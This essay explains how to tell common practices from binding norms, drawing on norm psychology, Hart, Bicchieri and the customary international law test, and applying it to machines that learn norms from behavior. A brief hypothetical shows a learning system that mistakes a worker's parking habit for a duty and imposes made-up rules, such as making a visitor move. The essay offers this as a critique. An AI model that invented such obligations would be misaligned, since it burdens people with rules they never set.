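# Telling what people do from what they hold binding when machines learn norms from behavior

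## What separates a common practice from a binding norm?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what its members may, must and must not do. Some are written in statutes, but many others have no known author, and newcomers learn them largely by watching. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, argue that artificial intelligence systems will have to learn norms too, because norms shift too much with context for anyone to write them out by hand. Watching people shows what they do, but people often do things they themselves consider wrong. International lawyers face the same problem when they derive unwritten law from the conduct of states, so they ask separately whether a practice is general and whether states accept it as law.

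Suppose 80% of drivers on a road exceed its speed limit of 30 miles per hour. A machine at the roadside has to work out how to drive there. It records the speed of every car and anything drivers, police and residents visibly do to one another, but it cannot read the signs.

The 80% is invented, but some real roads come close. The BBC's *Drivers prone to speeding on 20mph roads, figures suggest* reported that 76% of cars on free-flowing 20 mph roads in England broke the limit in 2024. Speeding was less common on other roads. The British government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads that year, and only 9% did on single carriageways under the national limit.

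The machine could be meant to learn what drivers on this road do, what they hold binding, or what they ought to do. The answers can differ. Most drivers may go at 36 mph, yet most may regard 30 as the limit and think they are breaking it. The right speed may be 20, because there is a school round the corner, or 40, because the council set the limit carelessly.

A record of speeds shows only what drivers do. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, exclude statistical regularities from their study because an observer can learn them directly. Learning what drivers hold binding requires further evidence of a sense of obligation, meaning that people treat a standard as binding whether or not it is law. Even perfect knowledge of what drivers hold binding would not establish what they ought to do, since a whole town can sincerely hold a bad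 rule binding.

### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) name part of this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. They call what most people do the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. They explain that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often what they typically do, so someone who copies the crowd usually chooses well with little thought.

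Their first experiment shows the difference between a common practice and a binding norm. The researchers put a handbill under the windshield wipers of 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage that had no trash cans, and counted who dropped it on the ground. Every two hours they switched the floor between heavily littered and clean. In the littered garage 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. The effect grew when an accomplice walked past and threw a handbill down, drawing attention to the floor. In that case 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% when the accomplice only walked past. A replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021), described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, again found that a clean or dirty setting influenced littering.

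The researchers treated the widely held American norm against littering as constant, and nothing in the garage changed it. Yet a machine that watched people by the elevator and copied the majority would have learned to drop the paper in one of the four conditions and to keep it in the other three.

Surveys of drivers show something similar for speed. Claims Journal (2015) reported figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety charity. In the past month, 44% of drivers had gone at least 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, and 65% called doing so completely unacceptable. If both figures describe the same sample, at least 9% of drivers had recently done what they called completely unacceptable. Newer results are less clear-cut. AAA Western and Central New York's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal*, on a national survey from August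 2026, reports that most drivers agree that posted limits are appropriate, while many also find 10 mph over acceptable. Those drivers may hold a limit binding, but one higher than the posted limit.

People also approve of many actions they don't consider obligatory. Most people approve of a driver who lets another car merge, without thinking that drivers are obliged to do so. An injunctive norm is therefore evidence, sometimes weak, of a sense of obligation.

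### Habits, rules and expectations

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained what it means for a group to hold a practice binding. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he compares a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads on entering a church. The two look alike to an outside observer because most people in each group do the expected thing when the occasion arises. But a man who keeps his hat on in church is criticized, while nobody is criticized for staying home on a Saturday. The group considers that criticism deserved, and often the man does too. At least some members must also see the behavior as a standard for the whole group. A habit requires none of this, and the cinema-goers need not even know that the others go.

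Hart calls this last feature the internal aspect of rules, and the attitude of those who accept a rule and use it as a guide the internal point of view. He requires a critical attitude, shown in rebukes, self-reproach, demands that others conform, admissions that such demands are fair, and words like "ought" and "must". He denies that the internal aspect is a feeling, since people can accept a rule without any sense of compulsion. An observer can see and hear most of the signs of a critical attitude, which is encouraging for machines that learn norms from behavior.

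People can accept a rule without thinking it morally right. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), stresses that on Hart's account people may accept rules out of self-interest, tradition or a wish to fit in, and that a judge may apply the law simply to collect a salary. The machine can therefore look for what drivers hold binding without having to settle any moral question about what they ought to do.

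In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart describes an observer much like the machine at the roadside. He watches a traffic signal for a while and says only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. He treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain, and misses that the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. A more diligent observer might also record sanctions, meaning any reactions that mark conduct as wrong, from a rebuke to exclusion or a penalty, and learn to predict them. He could then live in the group without getting into trouble.

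Hart thinks a likely penalty is not enough to make a norm binding, because people can have an obligation even when they are unlikely to suffer for breaching it. A man who has bribed the police still has the duty he is evading. A machine that had learned only to predict penalties would ignore the speed limit at three in the morning, or wherever it had never seen a patrol car. Drivers who brake before a speed camera and speed up after it may acknowledge the limit as binding or may only dislike fines, so their behavior is ambiguous evidence. Expecting a penalty also does not reliably keep people within the limit. According to AAA (2025), the American motoring association, 58% of drivers believed they would be caught driving 15 mph over the limit, and about half had driven that fast in the past month.

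None of this requires the machine to accept the rule itself. Hart allows for an outside observer who reports that a group's members accept a rule, and Shapiro points out that Hart, as a theorist, is in that position. It is a reasonable position for a learning system to aim for, since it requires only that the system represent other people's acceptance correctly, whatever else may or may not be going on inside it.

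Hart's account is hard to apply to the speeding example because he says that a social rule, like a habit, exists only where most of the group conform, and on this road most do not. On a strict reading, then, there is no social rule against exceeding 30. The limit can still be law. Hart holds that legal systems contain a "rule of recognition", an accepted test for which rules belong to the system, and a limit enacted by the proper authority meets such a test however people drive. But a machine that cannot read signs is unlikely to know what the statute says. Alternatively, the drivers' social rule could be a higher limit, perhaps 40, which most of them do respect. The 2026 survey gives that some support, though it hardly shows that drivers have stopped regarding the posted figure as the limit.

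The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who studies social norms, gives a definition that works better for rules most people break. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she distinguishes two beliefs a person may have about others. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough other people follow the rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough other people think one should follow it, and may sanction those who don't. She defines a rule as a social norm in a population when enough people know of it and would prefer to follow it provided they have both expectations. A rule can therefore be a social norm even when people are not following it.

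A norm can exist even when people don't follow it. Bicchieri's most striking example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and leave them owing a favor. An observer would have seen hardly anyone return a favor, yet the norm of returning favors explained why they did the repairs at night.

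A driver may believe that her neighbors think she should keep to 30, but see every day that they don't keep to it themselves. She then has the normative expectation without the empirical one. Since her willingness to comply depended on both, she drives at 36 like everybody else. A few thousand drivers like her produce the 80%, even though no one has changed their mind about the limit. This stretches Bicchieri's terms somewhat, because she reserves "social norm" for informal rules and lists traffic rules among conventions, where people mainly want to do whatever others are doing. That fits driving on the right, but it fits a speed limit less well because a driver in a hurry gains by breaking the limit alone. The pair of expectations seems to describe her situation whatever the rule is called.

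An observer at the roadside would see the same breaches if drivers had rejected the limit outright, and some have. The BBC report mentions a survey by the RAC, a British motoring organization, in which half of those who admitted speeding on 20 mph roads said it was because they found the limit inappropriate.

### What a machine takes from a demonstration

A demonstration is a recorded piece of behavior from which a machine learns, in this case one car passing at one speed. A policy determines which action the machine takes in each situation, such as "on this road, in dry weather, drive at 36". The simplest way to use demonstrations is to fit a policy that reproduces them. In value learning, a more ambitious approach, the machine tries to infer from behavior or judgments what it should pursue or respect, and then works out its own actions from that. It often stores the result as a reward function,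 a numerical score for outcomes or actions that it tries to maximize. A reward function for driving might add points for arriving early and subtract points for a collision. It might also subtract points for exceeding 30, but only if the machine had inferred that penalty from the evidence.

If the machine just copies the majority, it drives at 36 mph and doesn't learn that drivers who exceed 30 are in breach and liable to a fine. It treats the 20% who obey the limit as outliers. Watching another million cars makes this worse by raising its confidence in 36. Averaging doesn't help either, since the BBC report gives a mean of 24 mph for the English 20 mph roads, and no rule sets that speed. Nearly half the drivers in the 2026 survey believed that matching the traffic is safer than obeying the sign. They may be right, but that is a claim about how people ought to drive, and supporting it takes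 evidence about crashes rather than a count of speeding cars.

Bicchieri, in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), writes that people have an "ingrained tendency to move from what is to what ought to be". A machine that infers rules from how often people do things has the same tendency, which leads to a second kind of mistake, treating a habit as a duty. An office worker might park in the same spot under a tree on 95 mornings out of 100. Nobody assigned it to her, and she doesn't mind parking elsewhere if a visitor takes it. By frequency alone, her habit looks far more binding than the speed limit, which only 20 drivers in 100 obey. A machine that learned it as a duty might circle the lot until the spot came free, or ask the visitor to move. The harm is small in this case, but a machine that made the same mistake everywhere would burden people with obligations none of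 them recognizes.

Olson and Forbus describe a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another kid throw peanut shells on the floor and looks to see whether anyone objects. No one does, which suggests to the child that throwing shells is not forbidden but leaves open whether it is required or optional. Olson and Forbus handle this ambiguity with Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that lets a learner assign belief to the pair "obligatory or optional" without dividing it between the two. Their system also stores how common a behavior is separately from whether it is permissible, so it can represent cheating as both frequent and forbidden.

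To tell a binding norm from a common practice, an observer has to see someone depart from the practice and see how others respond. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, recommends that machines look for this evidence. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that people who enter an unfamiliar community can work out its norms from what it punishes, whereas many models of norms use only compliance. She adds that groups also enforce "silly rules", which have arbitrary content and no direct effect on anyone's welfare. So if the same driver always parks under a tree, a machine cannot dismiss this as a mere habit just because parking there serves no purpose. It has to see someone else take the spot and how others react. If nobody else ever parks there, the record of who parked where is consistent with both a habit and a rule.

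## How do international lawyers identify a binding custom?

International lawyers face the problem of the parking space on a much larger scale. No legislature makes law for every state, so lawyers have to infer much of international law from what governments do and say. But governments do many things regularly without thinking that they have to.

International lawyers take their test from Article 38(1)(b) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that decides disputes between states. Under this article, the Court applies "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers find two elements in this phrase, and a customary rule exists only where both are present. A general practice is conduct that is widespread, representative and consistent among those whose conduct counts. Acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*, is the conviction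 that the law requires, permits or prohibits the practice, rather than that the practice is merely usual or convenient.

The main official guide to the test is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission is a body of legal experts under the UN General Assembly. Its *Identification of customary international law* recounts that the Commission worked on the subject from 2012, with Michael Wood as rapporteur, and that in December 2018 the General Assembly took note of the sixteen conclusions and commended them to the attention of anyone who has to identify such rules.

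The test's history is less settled than its authority suggests. Bradley (2014), in *A State Preferences Account of Customary International Law Adjudication*, points out that Article 38 oddly treats custom as evidence of practice, whereas lawyers now treat practice as an ingredient of custom. The committee that drafted the phrase in 1920, for the Court's predecessor, rejected a version closer to the modern test. Many scholars trace the second element to the French jurist François Gény, who in 1899 wanted to separate binding custom from mere social usage. He suggested asking whether the people who follow a practice feel bound by an unexpressed legal rule. Gény was writing about private law within a country, so he had the customs of ordinary people in mind. Applying his test to drivers or diners is therefore closer to its original use than it may seem.

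### Whose conduct counts, and what counts as practice

A lawyer first has to decide whose behavior to record. The International Law Commission mainly counts the behavior of states. It also counts that of international organizations in some cases, most clearly where members have given them exclusive powers, as European Union members have in certain fields. The conduct of companies, charities, armed groups and private individuals does not count, however many of them do the same thing, though it can matter indirectly when states endorse it or react to it. Fishing crews that cross into foreign waters every night do not create a custom, but a coast guard that knowingly lets them through might. Anyone recording drivers faces a similar choice, and probably shouldn't count an ambulance on an emergency call toward the practice of ordinary motorists.

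A state's conduct includes not only its diplomacy but also what its legislators, judges, soldiers and police do in an official capacity, and how it treats its own nationals. Words count as well as physical acts. The Commission regards this view as generally accepted, though some writers would include only physical acts. A practice can even consist entirely of words, as with diplomatic protests. No form of practice automatically outranks another. Other states must know of the conduct, presumably because they can't accept or resist something they have never heard of.

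Doing nothing can also count as practice, but only if the state deliberately refrains from acting, and a lawyer may not assume that it did. A landlocked country that never seizes foreign fishing boats, for example, is not thereby following a rule against seizing them.

Before comparing states, the lawyer gathers all the available evidence about each one. The Commission illustrates this with *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), in which Italy argued that foreign states have no immunity from lawsuits over what their armed forces did in a war. A judgment of the Greek Supreme Court supported Italy. But a special Greek court took the opposite view, the Greek government refused to enforce the first judgment, and the Supreme Court itself later decided differently. The International Court concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument. A researcher who had collected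 only the first judgment would have wrongly counted Greece as supporting Italy.

### When a practice is general

No fixed number of states makes a practice general. The Commission expects wide participation in practices concerning diplomatic relations, because all states conduct them, but less practice may be enough where occasions to act are rare. Not every state has to take part, but those that do should include states that had a chance to apply the supposed rule, and they should represent different regions and interests.

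Lawyers pay particular attention to "specially affected" states, meaning those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on navigation, they need to look at coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly, and for a rule on foreign investment, at the countries that send and receive capital. The Commission adds that the term has nothing to do with power. Applied to a road, this approach would include pedestrians, whom a count of cars leaves out.

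The practice must also be consistent, or what the Court calls "virtually uniform". In the *Fisheries* case (1951), Britain argued that Norway was bound by a rule limiting the line a state may draw across the mouth of a bay to ten miles. Some states had adopted that limit but others had adopted different ones, so the Court found no general rule. Lawyers compare only cases in which the same or a similar issue arose. They don't require perfect consistency, since a state can breach a rule without showing that the rule is gone. The practice doesn't have to be old either, although the Commission denies that "instant custom" exists.

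### What shows acceptance as law

Governments routinely roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, and a host who left it out would be rude but would not breach any legal obligation. The practice could probably pass every test of generality, but the International Law Commission uses it as an example of a practice that makes no law, because no government thinks the law requires the carpet.

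Acceptance as law means that states follow a practice with a sense of legal right or obligation. The Commission distinguishes this from courtesy, political expediency and convenience, and finds no rule where states act only from such motives. Convenience does not rule out acceptance as law, because a state may find it convenient to do what it also regards as its duty.

Cho, in *Why Do Nations Obey Custom?*, calls the idea that states have subjective experience a useful legal fiction. A state has no mind, so lawyers look for its convictions in what officials say and do in its name. The Commission regards an express public statement that international law requires, permits or prohibits something as the clearest evidence. It also lists as evidence government legal opinions, military manuals, diplomatic letters, court decisions and treaty provisions. A considered statement carries more weight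 than an impulsive one, and a minister's usually carries more than a junior official's. If a state follows a practice while declaring that no rule requires it, the declaration can cancel the effect of the conduct.

Lawyers look for acceptance both among the states that engage in a practice and among those in a position to react to it. This acceptance must be broad and representative, with little or no objection, but it need not be unanimous.

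The Commission insists on a separate inquiry into each element because either can exist without the other. States may follow a practice without accepting it as law, which is mere usage, or hold a belief about the law that no practice supports, which is mere aspiration. Also, if lawyers took uniform conduct as proof of the conviction behind it, any practice that passed the first part of the test would automatically pass the second, and even rolling out red carpets would count as a legal obligation. The same document can serve both inquiries, but the lawyer has to read it separately for each. A judgment that grants a foreign state immunity is an act of the state, and the judges' reasons may show whether they thought international law required it.

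In the *Asylum* case (1950), the evidence was insufficient on the second inquiry. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician whom his government accused of leading a military rebellion, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia claimed that, by a custom among Latin American states, the country granting asylum could decide alone and finally that an offense was political. It could cite many cases of embassy asylum, but the Court, in passages that the Commission quotes, found the record full of contradictions and heavily influenced by political expediency. Colombia had not shown that states granting asylum did so as of right, or that the states hosting the embassies respected it as a duty, since a government may also let an opponent leave because it wants him gone.

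*North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969) shows the need for conviction more clearly than *Asylum*, where the practice itself was also inconsistent. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed between themselves and Germany by equidistance, which means drawing a line whose every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Germany's coast curves inward, so two such lines would have converged and left it a small share. The method appeared in a 1958 Geneva convention that Germany had signed but never ratified, so its neighbors argued that equidistance had become custom. The Court considered some fifteen boundaries that states had drawn this way. It observed that more than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, and so were presumably just applying it. Nothing showed that the rest had chosen equidistance because they thought custom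 obliged them to, and more examples would not by themselves have proved that belief.

The Commission says that complying with a treaty because one has signed it is not acceptance of a customary rule. States give better evidence of acceptance when they follow the treaty's terms toward countries outside it, since the treaty cannot explain that conduct. Similarly, a bus driver who keeps to 30 because the company docks his pay for speeding provides little evidence of what drivers hold binding, but he provides more if he also keeps to 30 in his own car.

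### Costly conduct and silence

Convenient conduct is weak evidence of obligation because states would probably do it anyway. The Commission regards practice as more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or burdens the state considerably.

A burdensome act can be much stronger evidence that a state accepts a rule than a convenient act, as some invented numbers show. Suppose states that accept a rule do something convenient 95% of the time, and states that don't accept it do the same thing 90% of the time. Seeing a state do it multiplies the odds that the state accepts the rule by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the act is burdensome, and accepting states do it 70% of the time compared with 10% for the others, a single observation multiplies the odds by seven. It would take about 36 independent observations of the convenient act to move the odds as far.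 A burdensome act still doesn't prove acceptance, because a state may do it to please an ally or because it was threatened, and the lawyer has to rule those explanations out.

Silence is harder to interpret. In *Fisheries*, the Court took other states' failure to object to Norway's way of measuring its waters as a sign that they did not think it unlawful. The Commission accepts such reasoning under two conditions. The practice must have called for a reaction, usually because it harmed the interests or rights of the state that kept quiet. That state must also have been able to react: it knew of the practice, or must have known, and had the time and means to respond. Even then, the state may have had another reason for its silence.

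The same conditions make sense for speeding. A pedestrian who says nothing as a car passes at 36 may not have noticed its speed, and could hardly have told the driver if she had, so her silence is no evidence that she accepts it. If residents knew about the speeding for years and could easily have complained to the council but never did, their silence would be better evidence of acceptance, though they may have thought complaining was useless.

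### When states abstain

Prohibitions are especially hard to detect because states that obey them leave few acts to record. The Commission says such cases are likely to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law. Courts have faced this difficulty since at least 1927.

In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try its crew over a collision, and pointed out that other states had hardly ever done so. The judges replied that this showed at most that states had often abstained from prosecuting. It would be evidence of a custom only if those states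 had abstained because they were conscious of a duty to do so. The Court also noted that in the few cases where another state had prosecuted, the flag state did not appear to have protested. Turkey won by the president's casting vote.

Prosecutors have many reasons not to bring a case, such as poor evidence or a willingness to leave the case to someone else. States later wrote much of what France wanted into treaties, so evidently many of them came to think it was a good rule. But that does not show they considered themselves bound by it in 1927.

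The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances, and the Court gave its advisory opinion in 1996. No state had used one in war since 1945. Some states argued that this restraint reflected a legal prohibition. Nuclear-armed states and several of their allies answered that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defense, and that the circumstances had fortunately not arisen. They cited the policy of deterrence, which depends on a credible possibility of use. The Court found states so deeply divided on what the restraint meant that it could not conclude from it that they accepted a prohibition as law. It also found no specific ban in the General Assembly's resolutions against nuclear weapons, several of which had met with many negative votes and abstentions. It held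 that using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but left open the extreme case of a state whose survival is at stake.

A taboo and a standing threat of retaliation could each explain fifty years without a nuclear attack, so another fifty years without one would not have helped the judges tell which explanation was right. They needed to know whether states believed they were obliged to refrain, and states disagreed about that.

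### How can a custom ever begin?

Critics have long complained that the test is circular. If a practice becomes law only when states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation, then the first states to follow it must have been mistaken about their obligation, because no rule yet existed. Bradley discusses this as the "chronological paradox". The nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny saw that the problem extends to every later act. If the first act doesn't count because it rests on an error, the second becomes the first and fails for the same reason, and so on.

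Many lawyers are not troubled by this paradox. Wood, the Commission's rapporteur, remarked that the theoretical difficulties discussed in books have rarely stopped anyone from applying the test. Bradley thinks the paradox deserves an answer and finds the usual ones inadequate. One answer is that the early states mistakenly believe they are already bound, but then a great many states would have to make the same mistake, and the least sophisticated governments would lead the development of the law. Another is that a powerful state announces a rule it knows does not exist, as Britain might have done in the nineteenth century with the world's strongest navy, and other states follow it. If they believe the announcement, they are also mistaken, and if they fear the navy, they are not acting from legal obligation. Other theorists hold that a usage becomes law in stages, but they do not explain how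 the last stage happens.

Other replies relax what the first states have to believe. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen required only that they think they are following some norm, legal or not. A chapter in *Panel 1 Customary International Law* (2025) redefines *opinio juris* as a general belief among states that an authoritative rule is desirable, now or in the near future. Bradley proposes that international judges look for the rules that the relevant states want to be binding from now on. All three proposals avoid the circularity, since a state can want a rule, or feel bound by a moral one, before any law exists. But wanting a rule is different from accepting that one applies. Most drivers might welcome a speed limit of 20 outside the school without thinking that they are under one, and a judge who fined them because of that wish would be making law rather than applying it.

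The paradox is less of a problem if we separate how a rule arises from how someone later recognizes it. The Commission limits its conclusions mainly to recognition. A lawyer who asks today whether ambassadors have immunity needs to know whether states now treat it as law, and doesn't need to know how the first states came to do so. The same is true for someone observing a bus queue. The paradox remains a problem for very new rules, because most of the evidence for them is early practice.

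Identifying a custom also involves circular reasoning. Governments perform many acts, and a chapter in *Theoretical Approaches to CIL and Its Interpretation* (Fortuna, Gorobets and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can pick out the relevant ones without already having a possible rule in mind, so state practice is never raw data. The chapter treats this circularity as unavoidable but logically harmless, provided that investigators admit it. The suspected rule determines where they look, but they still have to weigh what they find. Cho is more critical and blames the separation of the two elements, conduct and conviction. Investigators must know what states accept to find conduct that complies with a rule, but they must know which conduct complies to find what states accept. Cho would treat the two elements as parts of one social process. That may well describe more accurately how customs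 develop, but it seems to give up the check that keeps courtesies such as red carpets out of the law.

### Do states follow custom or only their interests?

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner raised a different doubt in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that much apparent custom is just states each acting in their own interest, when those interests happen to coincide. They attribute other cases to coercion by stronger states, or to cooperation or coordination for mutual gain. Bradley quotes their conclusion that customary law is not an outside influence on what states do.

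Cho recounts a famous American case that illustrates the dispute. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the United States Navy captured two Spanish-flagged fishing boats off Cuba. The Supreme Court ruled that the law of nations forbade the captures, and traced the exemption for such boats back to Henry IV of England. Goldsmith and Posner would say that a navy may spare fishing boats because they are worth little and chasing them takes warships away from the fighting. If so, centuries of sparing them are not evidence of a binding rule. The judgment is better evidence, because American judges were ruling against their own navy.

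Defenders of the test can accept much of this objection. The Court refused to find custom in *Asylum* partly because convenience explained the conduct well, so lawyers already agree that coinciding interests do not make law. If Goldsmith and Posner are right about some practice, it was never custom. Their objection becomes serious only if nearly all accepted customs would fail the test for the same reason.

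Self-interest and a sense of obligation can also coexist. A government may accept the immunity of ambassadors to keep its own ambassadors safe, and still regard an attack on a foreign embassy as a wrong that calls for protest and compensation. Shapiro makes this point about Hart when he says that people can accept a rule for selfish reasons. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, whom Bradley contrasts with Goldsmith and Posner, concludes that customary law may in theory be effective because states that break rules damage their reputations and invite retaliation.

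To settle whether states follow a rule because they consider it binding or because it serves their interests, we would need cases in which the rule clearly conflicts with those interests. Conduct that seems to leave a state worse off is therefore especially useful evidence. But a determined skeptic can redescribe almost any such sacrifice as serving a longer-term interest. Some of the disagreement is thus about what counts as an interest, and more records of state conduct will not resolve that part.

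### Do courts apply the test?

International judges routinely recite the two elements, but several scholars have found that they seldom use them to establish a rule. In *Customary International Law*, Choi and Gulati (2015) examined what international courts rely on when they find custom. Choi and Gulati conclude that the courts ignore the textbook test, which the two scholars consider difficult and perhaps impossible to apply. Courts that followed it might never find a new custom, but they often do find one, mainly by looking to treaties. Choi and Gulati trace scholars' interest in the question to Iraq's roughly $140 billion in debt from the Saddam Hussein era. Lawyers wanted to know whether custom excuses a new government from paying an odious predecessor's debts, so they had to ask what evidence a court would accept.

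Lawyers usually call the two-element test inductive, since it moves from instances to a rule, and contrast it with deduction from broader principles. Talmon (2014), in *Determining Customary International Law*, examined the reasoning of the International Court of Justice and found that the Court mainly asserts rules rather than deriving them by either method.

For *The International Court of Justice and the Judicial Politics*, Petersen (2016) read every judgment and advisory opinion from 1949 to 2015 in which the Court confirmed a customary rule, and found 95 rules in 48 decisions. He counted each rule once, at its first appearance, and noted every type of argument the Court gave for it. Many rules had more than one, so the shares of rules supported by each type add up to more than 100%.

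| Type of argument | Rules, out of 95 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 45 | 47.4% |
| Consent of the parties to the case | 29 | 30.5% |
| Precedent | 17 | 17.9% |
| Resolutions of international institutions | 15 | 15.8% |
| General reference to state practice | 12 | 12.6% |
| Assertion | 10 | 10.5% |
| What an institution needs in order to function | 6 | 6.3% |
| Fairness | 3 | 3.2% |

The Court did not base its finding in any of the 95 on a detailed analysis of what individual states had done. Petersen reports far less assertion than Talmon, mostly because they define it differently. Talmon also counts references to treaties, resolutions and the Commission's work as assertion, while Petersen counts only rules that the Court announces without trying to justify them.

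The Court sometimes examines practice closely, usually when it goes on to reject a rule, as in *Asylum* and *North Sea*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Induction, Assertion and the Limits of the Existing Methodologies* offers an explanation. With more than 190 states and a demand for near uniformity, close scrutiny tends to undermine almost any supposed rule, and a court that listed its evidence would invite the complaint that it had not listed enough. Petersen adds that judges have to select their examples, which can look like taking sides, while relying on a widely accepted treaty or the agreement of both parties looks more impartial. Even *Jurisdictional Immunities*, which Bradley considers unusually thorough, drew on the legislation of only ten states and court decisions from about a dozen.

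Some defenders reply that a court may have done the work even if it does not show the proof. Omri Sender and Wood, as reported in the Cambridge International Law Journal, regard assertion as a way of stating a familiar conclusion, not a method for reaching one. A chapter in *The Practice of Customary International Law Across Various Fora* (Merkouris, Kammerhofer and Arajärvi, 2022) describes the practical limits. No court can survey almost 200 states on every point, many records are unavailable or in languages the judges do not read, and well-established rules hardly need proving again. The chapter still calls the habit of asserting rules without proof unsatisfactory, because in law, as in mathematics, even a correct answer may not stand up unless the working is shown.

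These studies measure what judges write, and Petersen concedes that this is an imperfect guide to why they decided as they did. He also left out the cases in which the Court rejected a rule, where the full test appears most often. The figures therefore do not show that the customs the Court recognizes are false. But the Court's record offers little evidence that working through the full test can establish a rule, and somewhat more that it can expose a weak claim. An automated version of the test would probably show the same imbalance.

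A court that relies on treaties can also avoid discussing state conduct that conflicts with the rule. In 2012 the Court cited human rights instruments to show that custom prohibits torture. Petersen objects that it should at least have discussed how much torture states still practice.

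## Why do widespread violations not automatically become the rule?

Petersen's complaint about torture reflects a wider problem. Governments often break rules that courts still treat as custom, and a lawyer who counted every violation as ordinary practice would have to give up many of those rules. International lawyers usually respond by citing a passage from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

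Nicaragua accused the United States of arming and paying the contras, rebels fighting its government, and of mining its ports and attacking its oil installations. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter's ban on force. They had to decide whether customary law contained a similar ban, and another on intervening in a state's internal affairs. A count of wars and covert operations since 1945 would have made both bans look doubtful. The judges admitted that violations of the ban on intervention were "not infrequent".

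In paragraph 186 the Court wrote that nobody should expect states to have followed these rules perfectly. States' conduct should in general be consistent with the rule, and inconsistent acts should "generally have been treated as breaches of that rule", not as signs of a new one. The Court added that if a state does something that looks incompatible with a recognized rule, but defends it by appealing to an exception or justification within the rule, its attitude confirms the rule, even if the defense is a bad one.

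The United States had made such an appeal. Its only legal defense was that it was helping El Salvador and other neighbors of Nicaragua resist an armed attack, relying on the collective self-defense exception to the ban on force. By relying on an exception, it accepted that the ban otherwise applied. The Court rejected the defense and upheld the rule.

The International Law Commission follows this reasoning in its commentary on conclusion 8, which requires a practice to be general. It accepts that breaches do not necessarily prevent a practice from being general, particularly when the state concerned denies the violation or expresses support for the rule. Similarly, a driver stopped at 45 mph who says she is rushing her son to the hospital concedes that her speed needs a justification, while a driver who says the road has no limit makes no such concession.

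### The rule needs other evidence

You can't call an act a breach without assuming a rule that it breaks. Suppose someone claims that drivers on our road hold a limit of 10 mph binding. Every car exceeds it, and the claimant replies that every car is in breach. If that reply is allowed, no record of speeds could be evidence against any proposed limit, however absurd.

The Court referred to acts incompatible with a "recognized" rule, and before it discounted any violations as evidence against this rule, it had grounds other than conduct for thinking that states recognized it. Both parties agreed that customary law restricts the use of force, but the Court held that their agreement was not enough and looked for wider acceptance. It found some in a 1970 General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states, and more in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the participating states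 undertook to refrain from force in their relations generally. It assessed states' conduct in light of that evidence.

The phrase "treated as breaches" does not specify who treats the conduct that way. If it means the investigator, the argument is circular, because the investigator assumes the rule in order to discount the evidence against it. The phrase helps someone who does not yet know the rule only if it means other states, whose protests and demands for compensation anyone can record without assuming the rule.

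Whether an excuse confirms a rule also depends on how likely people are to make that excuse when they don't hold the rule binding. Suppose half of drivers exceed a speed limit when they hold it binding, and 80% do when they don't. Seeing one driver speed then multiplies the odds that drivers hold the limit binding by 50/80, or about 0.63. Asked why she sped, the driver makes an excuse. If 80% of speeding drivers who hold the limit binding would do so, and only 10% of the others, her excuse multiplies the odds by eight. Together, the speeding and the excuse multiply them by five, so the Court's conclusion follows. But if a police officer asks, perhaps 60% of speeding drivers who don't hold the limit binding would make an excuse too. The combined factor drops to about 0.83, which makes the episode slight evidence that drivers don't hold the limit binding. The figures are made up, but they show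 that an excuse is better evidence when the listener has no power to punish.

### Torture

Torture is the hardest common example, because so many governments practice it. Amnesty International reported in 2014 that it had documented torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. That figure counts a state with a few brutal police stations the same as one that tortures as policy. A count of detainees might show that most states don't torture most prisoners, but the record of compliance still isn't close to uniform.

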